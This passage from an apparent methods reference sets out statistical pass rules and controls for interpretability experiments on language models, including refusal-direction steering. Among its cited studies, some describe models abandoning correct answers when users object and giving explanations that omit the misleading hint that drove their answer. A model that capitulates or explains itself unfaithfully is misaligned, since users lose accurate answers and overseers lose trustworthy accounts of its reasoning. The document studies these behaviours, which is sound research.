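| A confidence interval excludes zero | A large effect or a large sample | Whether the effect matters, and any variation the researcher didn't resample |
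| The effect exceeds a minimum size | A large effect | The uncertainty of the estimate |
| The effect exceeds a control's | Doing more than an arbitrary change does | Explanations the control doesn't cover |

The sign rule becomes harder to meet as the test includes more cells, so adding seeds lowers the chance of passing even though it improves the estimate. Suppose a component has a real effect, and each cell comes out positive 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All the cells will then be positive 74 per cent of the time with six cells, but only 36 per cent of the time with twenty.

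Requiring only a minimum share of passes allows for a few failures, but results near the threshold can pass or fail by luck. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues try to switch a model's answer from one country's capital to another's by changing a single fitted component. At each of three layers, at least 60 per cent of the questions must pass a combined test. In one partition, Gemma scored 32, 32 and 31 out of 52, missing the threshold at one layer by one question. In the other partition, it missed at all three layers. Even if all 52 questions were independent, the standard error of such a share would be about seven percentage points.

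An interval reflects both the size of an effect and the noise in its estimate, but with enough evaluation examples it will exclude zero even when the effect is too small to matter. Requiring a minimum effect size solves that problem and also lets researchers claim that an effect is absent. Wei and colleagues tested whether deleting the shared routing direction at five layers in a row does more damage than deleting it once. They decided beforehand to treat an extra loss below 10 per cent of the answer margin as negligible. The extra loss was 0.21 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.45 per cent. This is better evidence of absence than a failed sign test, which could also result from noise.

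Some measurements need an upper limit as well as a lower one. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added up what each part of the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct contributes to a direction for refusal, then divided the sum by the true total. The ratio should have been about 1, but the test only required it to be at least 0.90, so a ratio of 3.05 passed. The calculation had left out a rescaling step, and adding it brought the ratio to 0.9999. A range of 0.90 to 1.10, which the paper now uses, would have caught the mistake.

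A rule that requires only a minimum effect size can pass a result that a control would overturn. Reblitz-Richardson also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for harmfulness and counted the replies that switched between compliance and refusal. In an earlier experiment without a control, steering had switched 23 per cent of replies, enough to pass such a rule. In the new test, the harmfulness direction switched none, while the most disruptive of 20 random directions switched most of the replies that had been close calls.

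### How often would chance meet the three-of-four rule?

Suppose a component has no effect, so that the sign in each cell is a coin flip. A fit passes if all six of its cells are positive, which has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. If all 24 cells are independent, the probability that at least three of the four fits pass is

4 × (1/64)³ × (63/64) + (1/64)⁴ ≈ 0.000015,

or 0.0015 per cent. But the cells aren't independent, because the fits share examples and the seeds probably change only the controls. The table shows how much this matters. The last two columns give the chance of passing when the effect is real and each cell is positive with probability 0.90 or 0.95.

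| Which cells vary independently | No effect | Real effect, 0.90 per cell | Real effect, 0.95 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.0015% | 36% | 71% |
| The six cells of each fit, while the four fits move together | 1.6% | 53% | 74% |
| Only the two partitions | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| None | 50% | 90% | 95% |

Wei and colleagues' test is probably closest to the third row. If so, a coin-flip effect would pass it about a quarter of the time.

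Their definition of a positive effect makes a false pass less likely than that, because the deletion has to do more damage than all eight random controls. If the deletion were just another random change, this would happen only one time in nine. With eight new controls for each of the three seeds, the deletion would have to beat all 24, which would happen one time in 25 in a single partition and one time in 625 in two independent partitions.

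However, the controls also differ from the deletion in that Wei and colleagues draw separate random vectors for every question, whereas a fitted direction is the same for all six questions in a partition. Averaging over six unrelated vectors evens out the controls' damage, so a meaningless direction can beat them by doing similar damage on every question. In the extreme case where each direction does exactly the same damage on every question, and damage is normally distributed across directions, a meaningless direction would beat all the controls in both partitions nearly one time in five.

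### Calibrating the rule with controls

The false-pass rate could therefore be far below one per cent or as high as one half, depending on correlations that readers can't check. Researchers can estimate it using components that should have no effect, such as directions fitted to scrambled labels. They refit each component leaving out each group in turn, test it with the same seeds and partitions, and apply the same rule. The estimate is the share of these components that pass.

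Estimating the false-pass rate precisely takes many control runs. If none of 20 control runs pass, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is still 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 control runs without a pass.

Ranking the real result among the controls takes fewer runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the component were another control. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the smallest possible p-value with B controls is 1/(B + 1), so 20 controls are enough to get below 0.05.

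Three fitting pairs are too few for this test. Their six questions can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so scrambling the labels can't give a p-value below 0.1. Four pairs allow 35 splits, and five pairs allow 126.

Calibration should also include components that ought to pass. Reblitz-Richardson took several directions for moral content in OLMo-3, left out one at a time, and measured how much of the omitted direction lay in the space fitted to the others. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, the omitted directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score at that token can't show that a direction is unrelated to morality, because directions known to be related to it also score low.

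### How often would a real effect fail?

If each cell has a 0.95 probability of being positive, the true effect in each is about 1.6 standard errors above zero. If the 24 cells are independent, their average is about eight of its own standard errors above zero. That is very strong evidence of an effect, yet the three-of-four rule would reject it 29 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.90 per cell, the average is still more than six standard errors above zero, but the rule would reject the effect 64 per cent of the time.

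The rule loses power because it counts signs instead of combining the measurements. If it used each fit's average over its six cells, all four averages would be positive more than 99 per cent of the time at either probability, still assuming independence.

Researchers should estimate power before they run the test, using the variation between examples in the screening data. Sometimes the estimate shows that more data won't help. Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating an experiment on Llama in which the ratio of two effects had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9. The model already refused nearly all of the requests, so the intervention could barely increase refusals. No feasible number of extra examples would have narrowed the interval enough, and it was better to test the opposite change, which could still affect the result.

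### Three of four, four of four, and the full fit

Under the three-of-four rule, a component could pass even if the fit on all three pairs fails. Calling this a pass would be strange, because researchers publish that fit and use it in later experiments.

The full fit should rarely fail when all three leave-one-out fits pass. If the effect is linear in the direction, the full fit's effect in any cell is the average of the three leave-one-out effects, so it must be positive when they all are. The full fit can fail alone only because researchers rescale each direction and the network isn't linear. Requiring it to pass therefore makes the test only slightly stricter and rules out these exceptions.

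It is harder to decide whether to require three positive fits or four. Suppose again that each fitting pair contributes only normal noise, the partitions are independent, and seeds make no difference. The full fit is then positive in both partitions 25 per cent of the time. At least three of the four fits are positive in both 18 per cent of the time, and all four are positive in both 6 per cent of the time. A test that allows one failure is therefore only slightly stricter than testing the full fit alone.

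Rather than allow a fit to fail, researchers can reasonably require every fit to pass if they average over cells and omit only balanced groups. Averaging restores the power lost by requiring all four fits to be positive in every cell, which would pass a real effect only 29 per cent of the time if the cells are independent and each passes with probability 0.95. Omitting balanced groups keeps the design intact, whereas omitting a pair can unbalance the fitting set and make a fit fail for reasons unrelated to the component.

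### Searching many layers

A rule with a false-pass rate of 1.6 per cent at one layer is much weaker if researchers apply it to all 36 layers of Qwen and report any that pass. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass by chance 43 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but researchers can't calculate it from the rule alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a BERT model whose weights are random, so it can't have learned anything about sentiment. The paper correlates the main directions of variation at each layer with whether film reviews are positive, and some of the correlations are significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

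The solution is to search the controls in the same way, trying every layer in each control run and recording the best result. The real component's best result must then beat most of the controls' best results. Statisticians call this a max-statistic correction. It requires no assumption about how similar the layers are, because the controls are tested on the same layers.

Choosing layers from earlier results causes the same problem if the final test reuses the data. Wei and colleagues did this in their refitting test, choosing layers where the full fit was already positive in both partitions. In the pure-noise example above, a component chosen this way would meet the three-of-four rule 72 per cent of the time. Their test is stricter because it adds random controls, and their evaluation on 24 new country pairs doesn't have this problem. Still, the pass counts at these layers are weaker evidence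 than they would be on new partitions.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

In the single-country experiment, Wei and colleagues registered four comparisons and required an interval above zero for each. One comparison, the effect of removal on later continent information, failed with eight random controls and again with sixteen. It would have passed with the second eight alone, with an interval from 185 to 2,292. They still counted it as a failure and wrote that a favourable set of controls doesn't justify upgrading the result. Without a fixed rule, someone could have reported only the second set.

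*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues more generally for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. If a claim then misses its threshold, researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim that the data support.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) is a thorough example of setting pass marks in advance. For each model, its researchers committed a short plan to version control before computing any results on the held-out data. The plan fixed the data split, the layers, how to compute the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. They then tested each prediction once and reported every outcome, including the misses. An author can change the date of a commit, so a copy on a server run by someone else is better evidence that the plan came first.

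Researchers can have good reasons to change a plan. In the studies behind *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), they dated each amendment and saved it before running the recalculation it allowed. Researchers who set a threshold after the estimate can say so. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) treats differences within five percentage points as equivalent, but states that this margin came after the estimate and is only a descriptive convention.

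Researchers can calibrate a rule before they register it by using control runs to see how often a result would pass by chance. These runs reveal nothing about the real component as long as the researchers haven't tested it yet.

### A registered threshold tested by intervention

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, set a threshold in advance and then checked whether directions that passed it had causal effects. They studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models 568 factual questions and pushed back after each answer, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They counted a change from a right answer to a wrong one as a flip.

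To fit a direction, they used questions on which a model had flipped under some objections and held firm under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it flipped, then averaged these differences over questions. They used AUROC to measure how well the direction separates flipping from holding firm, scoring each question's conversations with a direction fitted to the other questions. This leave-one-out procedure tests prediction on unseen questions, but unlike the test of Wei and colleagues, it doesn't show how the causal effect changes between fits.

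To pass the registered gate, a model needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeded the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations, with both the average and the standard deviation estimated from 20 shuffles. The positive control was a direction fitted to separate conversations with an objection from those without. It scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the method can find a direction when there is an obvious one. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate.

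Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models and measured flips on questions they had not used for fitting. One of the three had failed the gate and served as a negative control.

| Model | AUROC | Passes the gate? | Flip rate before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | No | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
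| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Yes | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Yes | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only removing the direction with an AUROC of 0.778 had a detectable effect, cutting flips by about a quarter. The direction with an AUROC of 0.632 was comfortably above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.580, so a rule based on significance alone would have passed it. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the threshold predicts whether removing it will have an effect.

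Three results are weak evidence for that conclusion. The lowest-scoring direction reduced flips by more than the middle one, so the effects don't follow the order of the scores. The interval for the negative control includes −4.8, so the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. (A reduction of the same *proportion* would be 6.5 points, just outside the interval.) The difference between the effects in the two Qwen models is 2.7 points, with an interval from about −3 to 8 if their errors are independent. Reblitz-Richardson warns against comparing two effects by which side of a threshold each falls on, because a difference in statistical power can then look like a difference in kind.

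The contrast with Llama is firmer, with a difference from Qwen2.5-7B of 6.2 points and an interval from about 1 to 11. But the two models come from different families, so something other than the AUROC may explain the difference. A null result also doesn't show that Llama has no internal representation of capitulation. As Joshi and colleagues note, removing one part may have no effect because the model spreads the information over several.

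The study's evidence on the gate is one pass with an effect, one pass without, and one failure whose effect remains uncertain. A bar of 0.75 would have separated these results perfectly, but only because it would have been chosen after seeing them. The obvious next test was Qwen2.5-14B, which passed at 0.720. The registration required a removal experiment on it, but Aamir and Bin Adil, who predict no effect, postponed the experiment under a spending limit they had also registered.

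That omission is the most important of the six deviations the researchers list. They also lowered one numerical check from 0.99 to 0.97 before collecting data (the observed value was 1.0000), dropped four exploratory positions for reading activations, used 200 shuffles instead of 20 for attention heads, and capped the length of inputs. Finally, two programs for running the models failed a check because they often produced different text, so the researchers dropped the requirement that the programs agree and stopped comparing results across them.

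Their search over attention heads shows that a registered rule can be faulty. The best of 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.840. This was above the max-statistic threshold of 0.821, but the registered rule also required each head to exceed its own shuffled average by two standard deviations. This head's shuffled scores varied so widely that it needed 0.924, so the model failed. Aamir and Bin Adil reported the failure as the main result and the max-statistic result as a sensitivity check. They did not apply the max-statistic correction to the main gate, although each AUROC there is also the best of several dozen layers. The correction could matter for Llama, which passed by only 0.010.

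### A default criterion

The following criterion is this reference's own proposal and not an established standard. It applies to one component in one model.

1. Divide the fitting examples into five to ten balanced groups. If the claim covers new wordings or topics, group the examples by wording or topic.
2. Run the controls first to check that the rule works. Then publish a dated plan that fixes the intervention, the layer or the search over layers, the predicted sign, the controls, and the smallest effect that would matter.
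3. Fit the component on all the groups, then once without each group. For every fit, average the effect over all seeds and partitions and subtract the average effect of random changes of the same size. Call the lowest of these averages the worst-fit effect.
4. Put at least 99 components fitted to scrambled labels through the same steps, including any search over layers.
5. Pass the component if its worst-fit effect is at least the smallest effect that would matter, and if no more than four of the 99 controls do as well.
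6. If the component doesn't pass, claim that the effect is absent only when the whole interval for the full fit lies below the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

The worst-fit effect covers the full fit and every refit, so the result can't depend on a single group of examples. Averaging over cells avoids the loss of power from counting signs. Comparing the effect with 99 controls keeps the false-pass rate at about 5 per cent however strongly the cells are correlated, as long as the scrambled labels are a fair comparison. An average can still hide a partition in which the effect has the wrong sign, so researchers should also publish every cell.

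The most serious objection is that researchers choose for themselves the smallest effect that matters. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines in the field, but warns against exact thresholds where the right value depends on the case. The same loss of answer margin may be trivial in a model with a large margin and decisive in one with a small margin. A researcher who sets the minimum very low can pass almost any real effect, and two components that pass under different minimums haven't met the same standard. Calibration can't solve this, because controls only show how large an effect chance can produce. Readers who disagree with the minimum can still compare the published worst-fit effect with a minimum of their own.

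## What can still be wrong with a finding that passes?

Refitting only exposes errors that differ between fits. Suppose the measured effect with fit f is

measured effect = τ + b + u(f),

where τ comes from the variable named in the claim, b is an error that every fit shares, and u(f) is an error that depends on the fitting examples. Refitting changes only u(f). If τ is zero and b is large, every fit has a large effect and the finding passes. Subtracting a control helps only if the control has the same b.

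### Scrambled labels can have most of the effect

Eftekharizadeh tests whether an explanation draws on a misleading hint, a sentence saying that an expert chose option X, which is an incorrect answer. The hint raises the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models, yet their explanations mention the expert less than 7 per cent of the time. An explanation might still depend on which option the expert chose, even if it doesn't mention the expert.

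To fit a direction, Eftekharizadeh records the activations with the expert naming X and again with the expert naming another wrong option, then subtracts one set from the other. Least squares fits one vector per option to these differences, and the direction for two options is the difference between their vectors, rescaled to length one. Each test question uses a direction fitted to other questions. The intervention removes this direction at the token where the model is about to answer. The score is the resulting shift in the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation, as a percentage of the shift from changing the expert's choice.

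The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. One control is a random direction that matches the activations' overall pattern of variation. The other is fitted by the same procedure, but with scrambled option labels.

| Direction removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Typical size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real labels | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 1 |
| Random | −0.10% | −0.03% | −0.07% | about 1.9 |
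| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.18% | 0.22% | 0.17% | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The real direction beats the random one under every seed, with intervals that exclude zero. But the scrambled directions have 61 to 76 per cent of the real direction's effect, so the result fails Eftekharizadeh's rule, which required the upper confidence limit on that share to be below 50 per cent. A test based only on the sign of the average effect would have passed the scrambled directions too, because all three had positive effects.

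The scrambled control may be stricter than it appears. Each scrambled direction is a weighted sum of the same activation differences, and the option vectors explain about 95 per cent of the variation in those differences on new questions. The scrambled directions therefore probably still contain information about the hint, mixed across options. The result is evidence against the claim that the effect depends on the particular pair of options, but it is weaker evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the hint. The real direction also had a larger effect than the scrambled one in all three seeds, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them.

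Activation patching needs a similar control. In Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This moved the prediction by 19.4 per cent of the natural shift when the copied run had the original hint and by 18.9 per cent when it had the other hint, so almost none of the effect depended on the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to a misalignment that put activations from the hint's tokens onto the question's tokens. A refit with the same misalignment would have reproduced the effect, but copying from a run with a different hint revealed the problem.

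### Controls can make smaller edits

Interventions can differ in size even when every direction has length one. If the state is (3, 1), removing the first coordinate moves it by 3 and removing the second moves it by 1. Researchers can check for this by measuring how far each intervention moves the state. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their random controls the same length as the real change.

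The check matters for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which met Eftekharizadeh's criterion. The successful intervention replaced the state's coordinate along the direction with the value it takes when the expert names the other option. Its effect was only 0.047 per cent of the natural shift (interval 0.020 to 0.075), but it exceeded the effects of both kinds of control under all three seeds. The scrambled directions produced 16 to 23 per cent of that effect.

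The scrambled controls moved the state only 36 to 39 per cent as far as the real direction did, and the random controls moved it about 8 per cent as far. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, scrambled edits as large as the real one would have had roughly 40 to 65 per cent of its effect, which is close to or above the limit. When Eftekharizadeh removed the directions instead, the edits were similar in size, but removing the real direction had no clear effect.

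Replacement unavoidably makes a larger edit along the real direction than along the control directions, because the real direction is fitted to how the state changes when the expert's choice changes. Enlarging the control edits to match would push the state further along the control directions than a real change of hint does. Researchers can report the comparison at both natural and equal edit sizes.

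The finding has a second problem that equal edits wouldn't fix. The model always explains answer X, so changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer. Every refit contains both changes, so separating them requires different prompts. Eftekharizadeh reports that the finding passed, describes both weaknesses, and leaves the criterion unchanged.

### An intervention can work by another route

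An intervention can change the answer through a part of the model that ordinary inputs never activate. Suppose two numbers in the model's state are (1, 0) for a sentence about a king and (−1, 0) for one about a queen. Later layers ignore the first number but would respond to a change in the second, and the model normally chooses between "he" and "she" using a different part of itself. Replacing the king's component along the direction (1, 1) with the queen's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The answer may then change because the second number is −1, a value no real sentence produces. The direction appears to carry gender, but the model doesn't use it for that on ordinary inputs.

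Makelov and colleagues described such a case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). According to Liu and Chen, Wu and colleagues replied by disputing how common such cases are in practice. Researchers can't easily settle this in an ordinary model because they don't know which pathway an intervention acted through.

Liu and Chen can tell which successes relied on a planted route by switching that route off. In three of their four types of route, individual neurons leave their normal range. For these types, the table shows the percentage of successes in which a planted route supplied more than half of the answer margin. The directions were trained with DAS after the routes were in place.

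| Model | "He" or "she" | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS searches for any direction that changes the answer, so it tends to find a planted route when that route is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Two more seeds in GPT-2 gave 92 to 96 per cent on the pronoun task. Each seed also came with newly planted routes, so the reliance on a hidden route was reproducible too.

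Strong interventions can activate hidden routes even if the researcher fitted the direction on a model that lacked them. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then planted the routes and applied the directions at 0.2 to 4 times the usual strength. On the pronoun task, 31 to 63 per cent of the successes in the three larger models relied mainly on a planted route.

Checking whether the altered activations look normal doesn't solve the problem. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures were worse than chance in all four models at detecting when an intervention had succeeded through a planted route. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted route, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

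The paper's own check forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer margin disappears. Its AUROC is 0.82 to 1.00 when the route pushes individual neurons out of range. In the fourth type of route, every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. The AUROC then falls to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also corrects unusual combinations does better in some settings but is at chance for pronouns in Qwen.

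In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The same test detected 80 to 94 per cent of successes through planted routes of the first three types, but at most 2.6 per cent of those through the fourth. The 0.8 per cent figure is therefore reassuring only about the first three types.

Liu and Chen found possible real cases in Qwen when they prevented DAS from using the site's main directions of variation. On verb agreement, about 30 per cent of the remaining successes relied on out-of-range activity. Because Qwen had no planted route to switch off, they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

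Researchers can also discourage DAS from using such routes. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that came through visible planted routes fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent.

### Removing a direction may leave the information behind

If removing a direction has no effect, the model may not need the information, or the removal may have left the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) checks for the second possibility by training a new probe on the activations after the removal.

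Jiang trained small models on three tasks in which the answer changes as the input goes on: tracking the depth of nested brackets, the combined result of a series of permutations, or whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After Jiang removed the direction used by the first probe, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

Refits can agree on a finding that is still wrong if the state contains the same information twice. Suppose the state is (y, y) and the first probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the model uses the first copy, its performance drops even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though it needs the information. Refits of the original direction could agree in either case, because they all leave the second copy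 untouched.

To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction, until no linear probe does better than chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. On the odd–even and permutation tasks, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing the larger subspace reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the near-zero effect of removing one direction that the models did not need the information.

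In one run of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, deleting 23 directions reduced the new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, without reducing the model's performance. This is much better evidence that a model doesn't need the linearly readable information, though it could still be using that information in a nonlinear form.

Results are also harder to interpret when more directions are removed. In the bracket task, Jiang reached the limit of 100 directions out of 128, and removing random subspaces of that size was enough to cause a loss of 31 to 64 per cent. Jiang matched the random subspaces by number of directions, so an audit of edit sizes would also be useful.

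Jiang's result matters for the later layers in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where deleting the shared routing direction had no positive effect beyond the controls. Each of the four fits was tested by deleting a single direction, so all four tests would miss a second copy of the request. Training a new probe to distinguish first-country from second-country questions after the deletion would show whether a copy remains. This problem affects the positive results at earlier layers less, because a loss well beyond the controls' is still evidence that the model depends on that direction, even if it has the same information elsewhere.

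### Faulty measurements can be stable

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines a mistake in removing attention heads. Each head produces its own output, and the attention block then mixes the outputs. To remove one head, researchers must set its output to zero before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized set of numbers after the mixing, when those numbers already contained contributions from every head.

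Huang compared the faulty and correct methods in GPT-2 small on a task that requires repeating the last of four words. The two methods' estimates of the 144 heads' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty method involves no random choices, so its ranking could easily look stable across refits. A software test can check for this error by confirming that the intervention zeroes one head's output before mixing and leaves the others unchanged.

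The scoring method can also produce a stable but meaningless result. GPT-2 gets none of Huang's addition questions right, so no intervention can lower its accuracy, and every refit would show no damage. It scores 99.5 per cent on the copying task, where an intervention can greatly reduce its confidence without changing its top answer, leaving accuracy the same. Huang therefore uses the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still fall in both cases.

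With the correct method, the ranking of heads was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the copying examples. Huang chose the top five heads on one half and tested them on the other, where removing a head lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either control matched the selected heads.

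The heads could still be important for tasks in general rather than for copying. Removing them lowered the log-probability by 0.139 more on copying than on addition, an unrelated task, which implies a loss of about 0.27 on addition. The extra loss on copying wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to beforehand. In the smaller model DistilGPT2, it was clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.001). The heads' effect in GPT-2 is repeatable and larger than the controls', but the comparison with addition showed that Huang has no firm evidence that it is specific to copying.

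In an experiment by Reblitz-Richardson, the choice of layer created a misleading difference between models. The experiment added harmful content to a request's activations or removed it, and compared the effects on refusal. At layer 16, adding had much more effect than removing in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in OLMo-3-7B. The models' asymmetry scores differed by 1.03 (interval 0.16 to 1.61), so Llama's refusals seemed unusually hard to reverse.

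Removing harmful content had a clear effect in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by layer 16 the model's refusal was already determined. When both models were tested at layer 12, the difference in asymmetry shrank to 0.26. Testing several layers exposed the original mistake, which refitting at layer 16 would have repeated.

Reblitz-Richardson also found the opposite problem, a working intervention that appeared to fail. Llama's refusals were already near their maximum, and swapping harmful content changed them erratically. The same swap changed Llama's moral judgments consistently, which showed that the swap worked. When an intervention gives erratic results, it is therefore useful to test it on a second outcome that it should change.

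These examples come from one research programme, and each type of failure appears in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the paper includes only the mistakes that someone caught, so readers can't use it to estimate how many remain.

### What refitting adds to these checks

Researchers can run all of these checks on a single fit, so a finding can pass them and still depend on one unusual example. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama's full fit had a clear effect on 24 new country pairs, but two of the four fits failed the refitting test, which more checks on the full fit alone wouldn't have revealed.

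The high rank correlation in Huang's study covers all 144 heads, but Huang selected the top five from one fixed half of the data and didn't try other splits. Selecting the heads again on several splits would show how often the same five rank highest.

Eftekharizadeh already fits each direction five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, but reports one average over all the questions. The intervals around that average treat the directions as fixed. Testing all five fits on the same new questions would measure how much the results vary between fits. Running the scrambled controls and the edit-size audit on each fit would also show whether the failure of specificity depends on which examples were used to fit the direction.

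It makes sense to test the instrument first, because refitting with a faulty one wastes computing time. Researchers can then run the controls and other checks on every refit, since a direction that is specific in one fit may not be specific in another.

Researchers can also find some shared errors by changing what the fits have in common, such as the template, and refitting, but no choice of fitting examples will reveal that an intervention is at the wrong point in the attention block.

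## How should a failure in one model be reported beside passes in others?

Llama's routing component failed the refitting test that Qwen's and Gemma's passed. Wei and colleagues disclose this, but readers can easily miss it. Reporting only that it failed also doesn't show whether the effect is absent, unstable or just hard to measure.

### Where the Llama result appears

The table shows what Wei and colleagues write about Llama's routing in each part of their paper.

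| Part of the paper | Llama's routing |
|---|---|
| Abstract | It has "no sustained routing-effect window under the same gates" |
| Results on new countries | Llama "does not meet the same fitting-robustness gate as Qwen and Gemma" |
| Robustness checks | The earlier routing effect doesn't meet the refitting criterion |
| Figure comparing the models | All three show the predicted decline, with no note about refitting |
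| Limitations | Small fitting sets limit generality, with no mention of Llama's failure |
| Conclusion | The remark from the abstract again |
| Appendix | Two of four fits pass at layers 15 and 24 |

The main text says that Llama failed, but not that it missed the criterion by one fit. The abstract, the figure and the conclusion don't mention the failure.

The remark in the abstract seems to cover this failure, but it comes from a separate analysis of timing. In that analysis, a layer passes only if deleting routing has a positive effect in both partitions and does more damage than random changes on at least 80 per cent of the questions. For continent-name answers, Qwen doesn't pass at any layer, and Gemma passes at only one. The abstract mentions only Llama's failure, so a reader would think Llama was the only model that failed, although Qwen failed the same test.

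In their conclusion, Wei and colleagues cite tests on new countries, request-specificity controls and repeated deletion as support for the handoff. They ran the last two checks only in Qwen, and they leave out the refitting test, on which the models' results differ. A clause in the abstract would have been enough to report that difference, such as "the earlier routing effect met our refitting criterion in two of three models".

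### Four kinds of failure

When a component misses a pass criterion, its effect may be opposite to the predicted one, change with the fitting examples, be measured too imprecisely, or be almost zero. The invented results below illustrate each case. The predicted effect is positive, and the smallest effect that would matter is 0.2.

| Outcome | Full fit | Three leave-one-out fits | 95% margin of error for each fit | Positive fits |
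|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −0.6 | −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 | ±0.1 | 0 of 4 |
| Unstable | 0.3 | 1.5, −0.3, −0.3 | ±0.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Too imprecise to tell | 0.1 | 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 | ±0.6 | 2 of 4 |
| Negligible | 0.01 | 0.05, −0.01, −0.01 | ±0.1 | 2 of 4 |

The last three rows have the same count as Llama, so counting signs can't distinguish them. In the unstable case, the fits differ by far more than their margins of error. In the imprecise case, the differences could all be noise. The last row is the only one where the data rule out an effect of 0.2 in every fit. Wei and colleagues similarly warn that, in their layer-by-layer results, failing to meet the stability rule is not evidence of zero effect.

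Subtracting a control can also make a result look like a reversal when it isn't one. For example, Qwen's routing effect at layer 32 is negative after the subtraction, although deleting routing did slight damage. In a true reversal, deleting routing would *raise* the correct answer's margin, so researchers should check the raw change before they call a result a reversal.

For Llama, the full fit's effect on the new countries is 0.102, clearly above zero, so the effect did not reverse in that fit. The pass counts don't show whether the result is unstable or too imprecise. Whether 0.102 is negligible depends on a threshold that nobody set.

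### What an equivalence test adds

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the effect is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against that. Let δ be the smallest effect that would matter, Ê the estimate and SE its standard error. With a large sample, the researcher can call the effect negligible at the 5 per cent level if

(δ − Ê)/SE > 1.645 and (Ê + δ)/SE > 1.645.

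This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent interval to lie entirely between −δ and δ. If only damage matters, the first condition is enough. Wei and colleagues used this one-sided form when they compared the extra loss from repeated deletion in Qwen with a limit of 10 per cent.

Even if the true effect is zero, the standard error must be at most about a third of δ for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. A small study will therefore usually fail both tests, showing neither an effect nor its absence, and should be reported as too imprecise to show either.

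The standard error must also include the variation between fits if the claim is about more than one fitted direction. With a jackknife over only three pairs, a t-distribution is more appropriate, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.92.

The choice of δ can change the result. Suppose Wei and colleagues had expressed the earlier routing effect as a share of the later content effect. That share is 1.2 per cent in Llama, 8.5 per cent in Qwen and 25 per cent in Gemma. If we treat the content effects as exact, the full fit's routing effect would be negligible in Llama but not in Qwen with a δ of 5 per cent, and negligible in both with a δ of 10 per cent. A researcher who picked δ after seeing these numbers could therefore choose which models appear to have the effect.

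### Finding the cause

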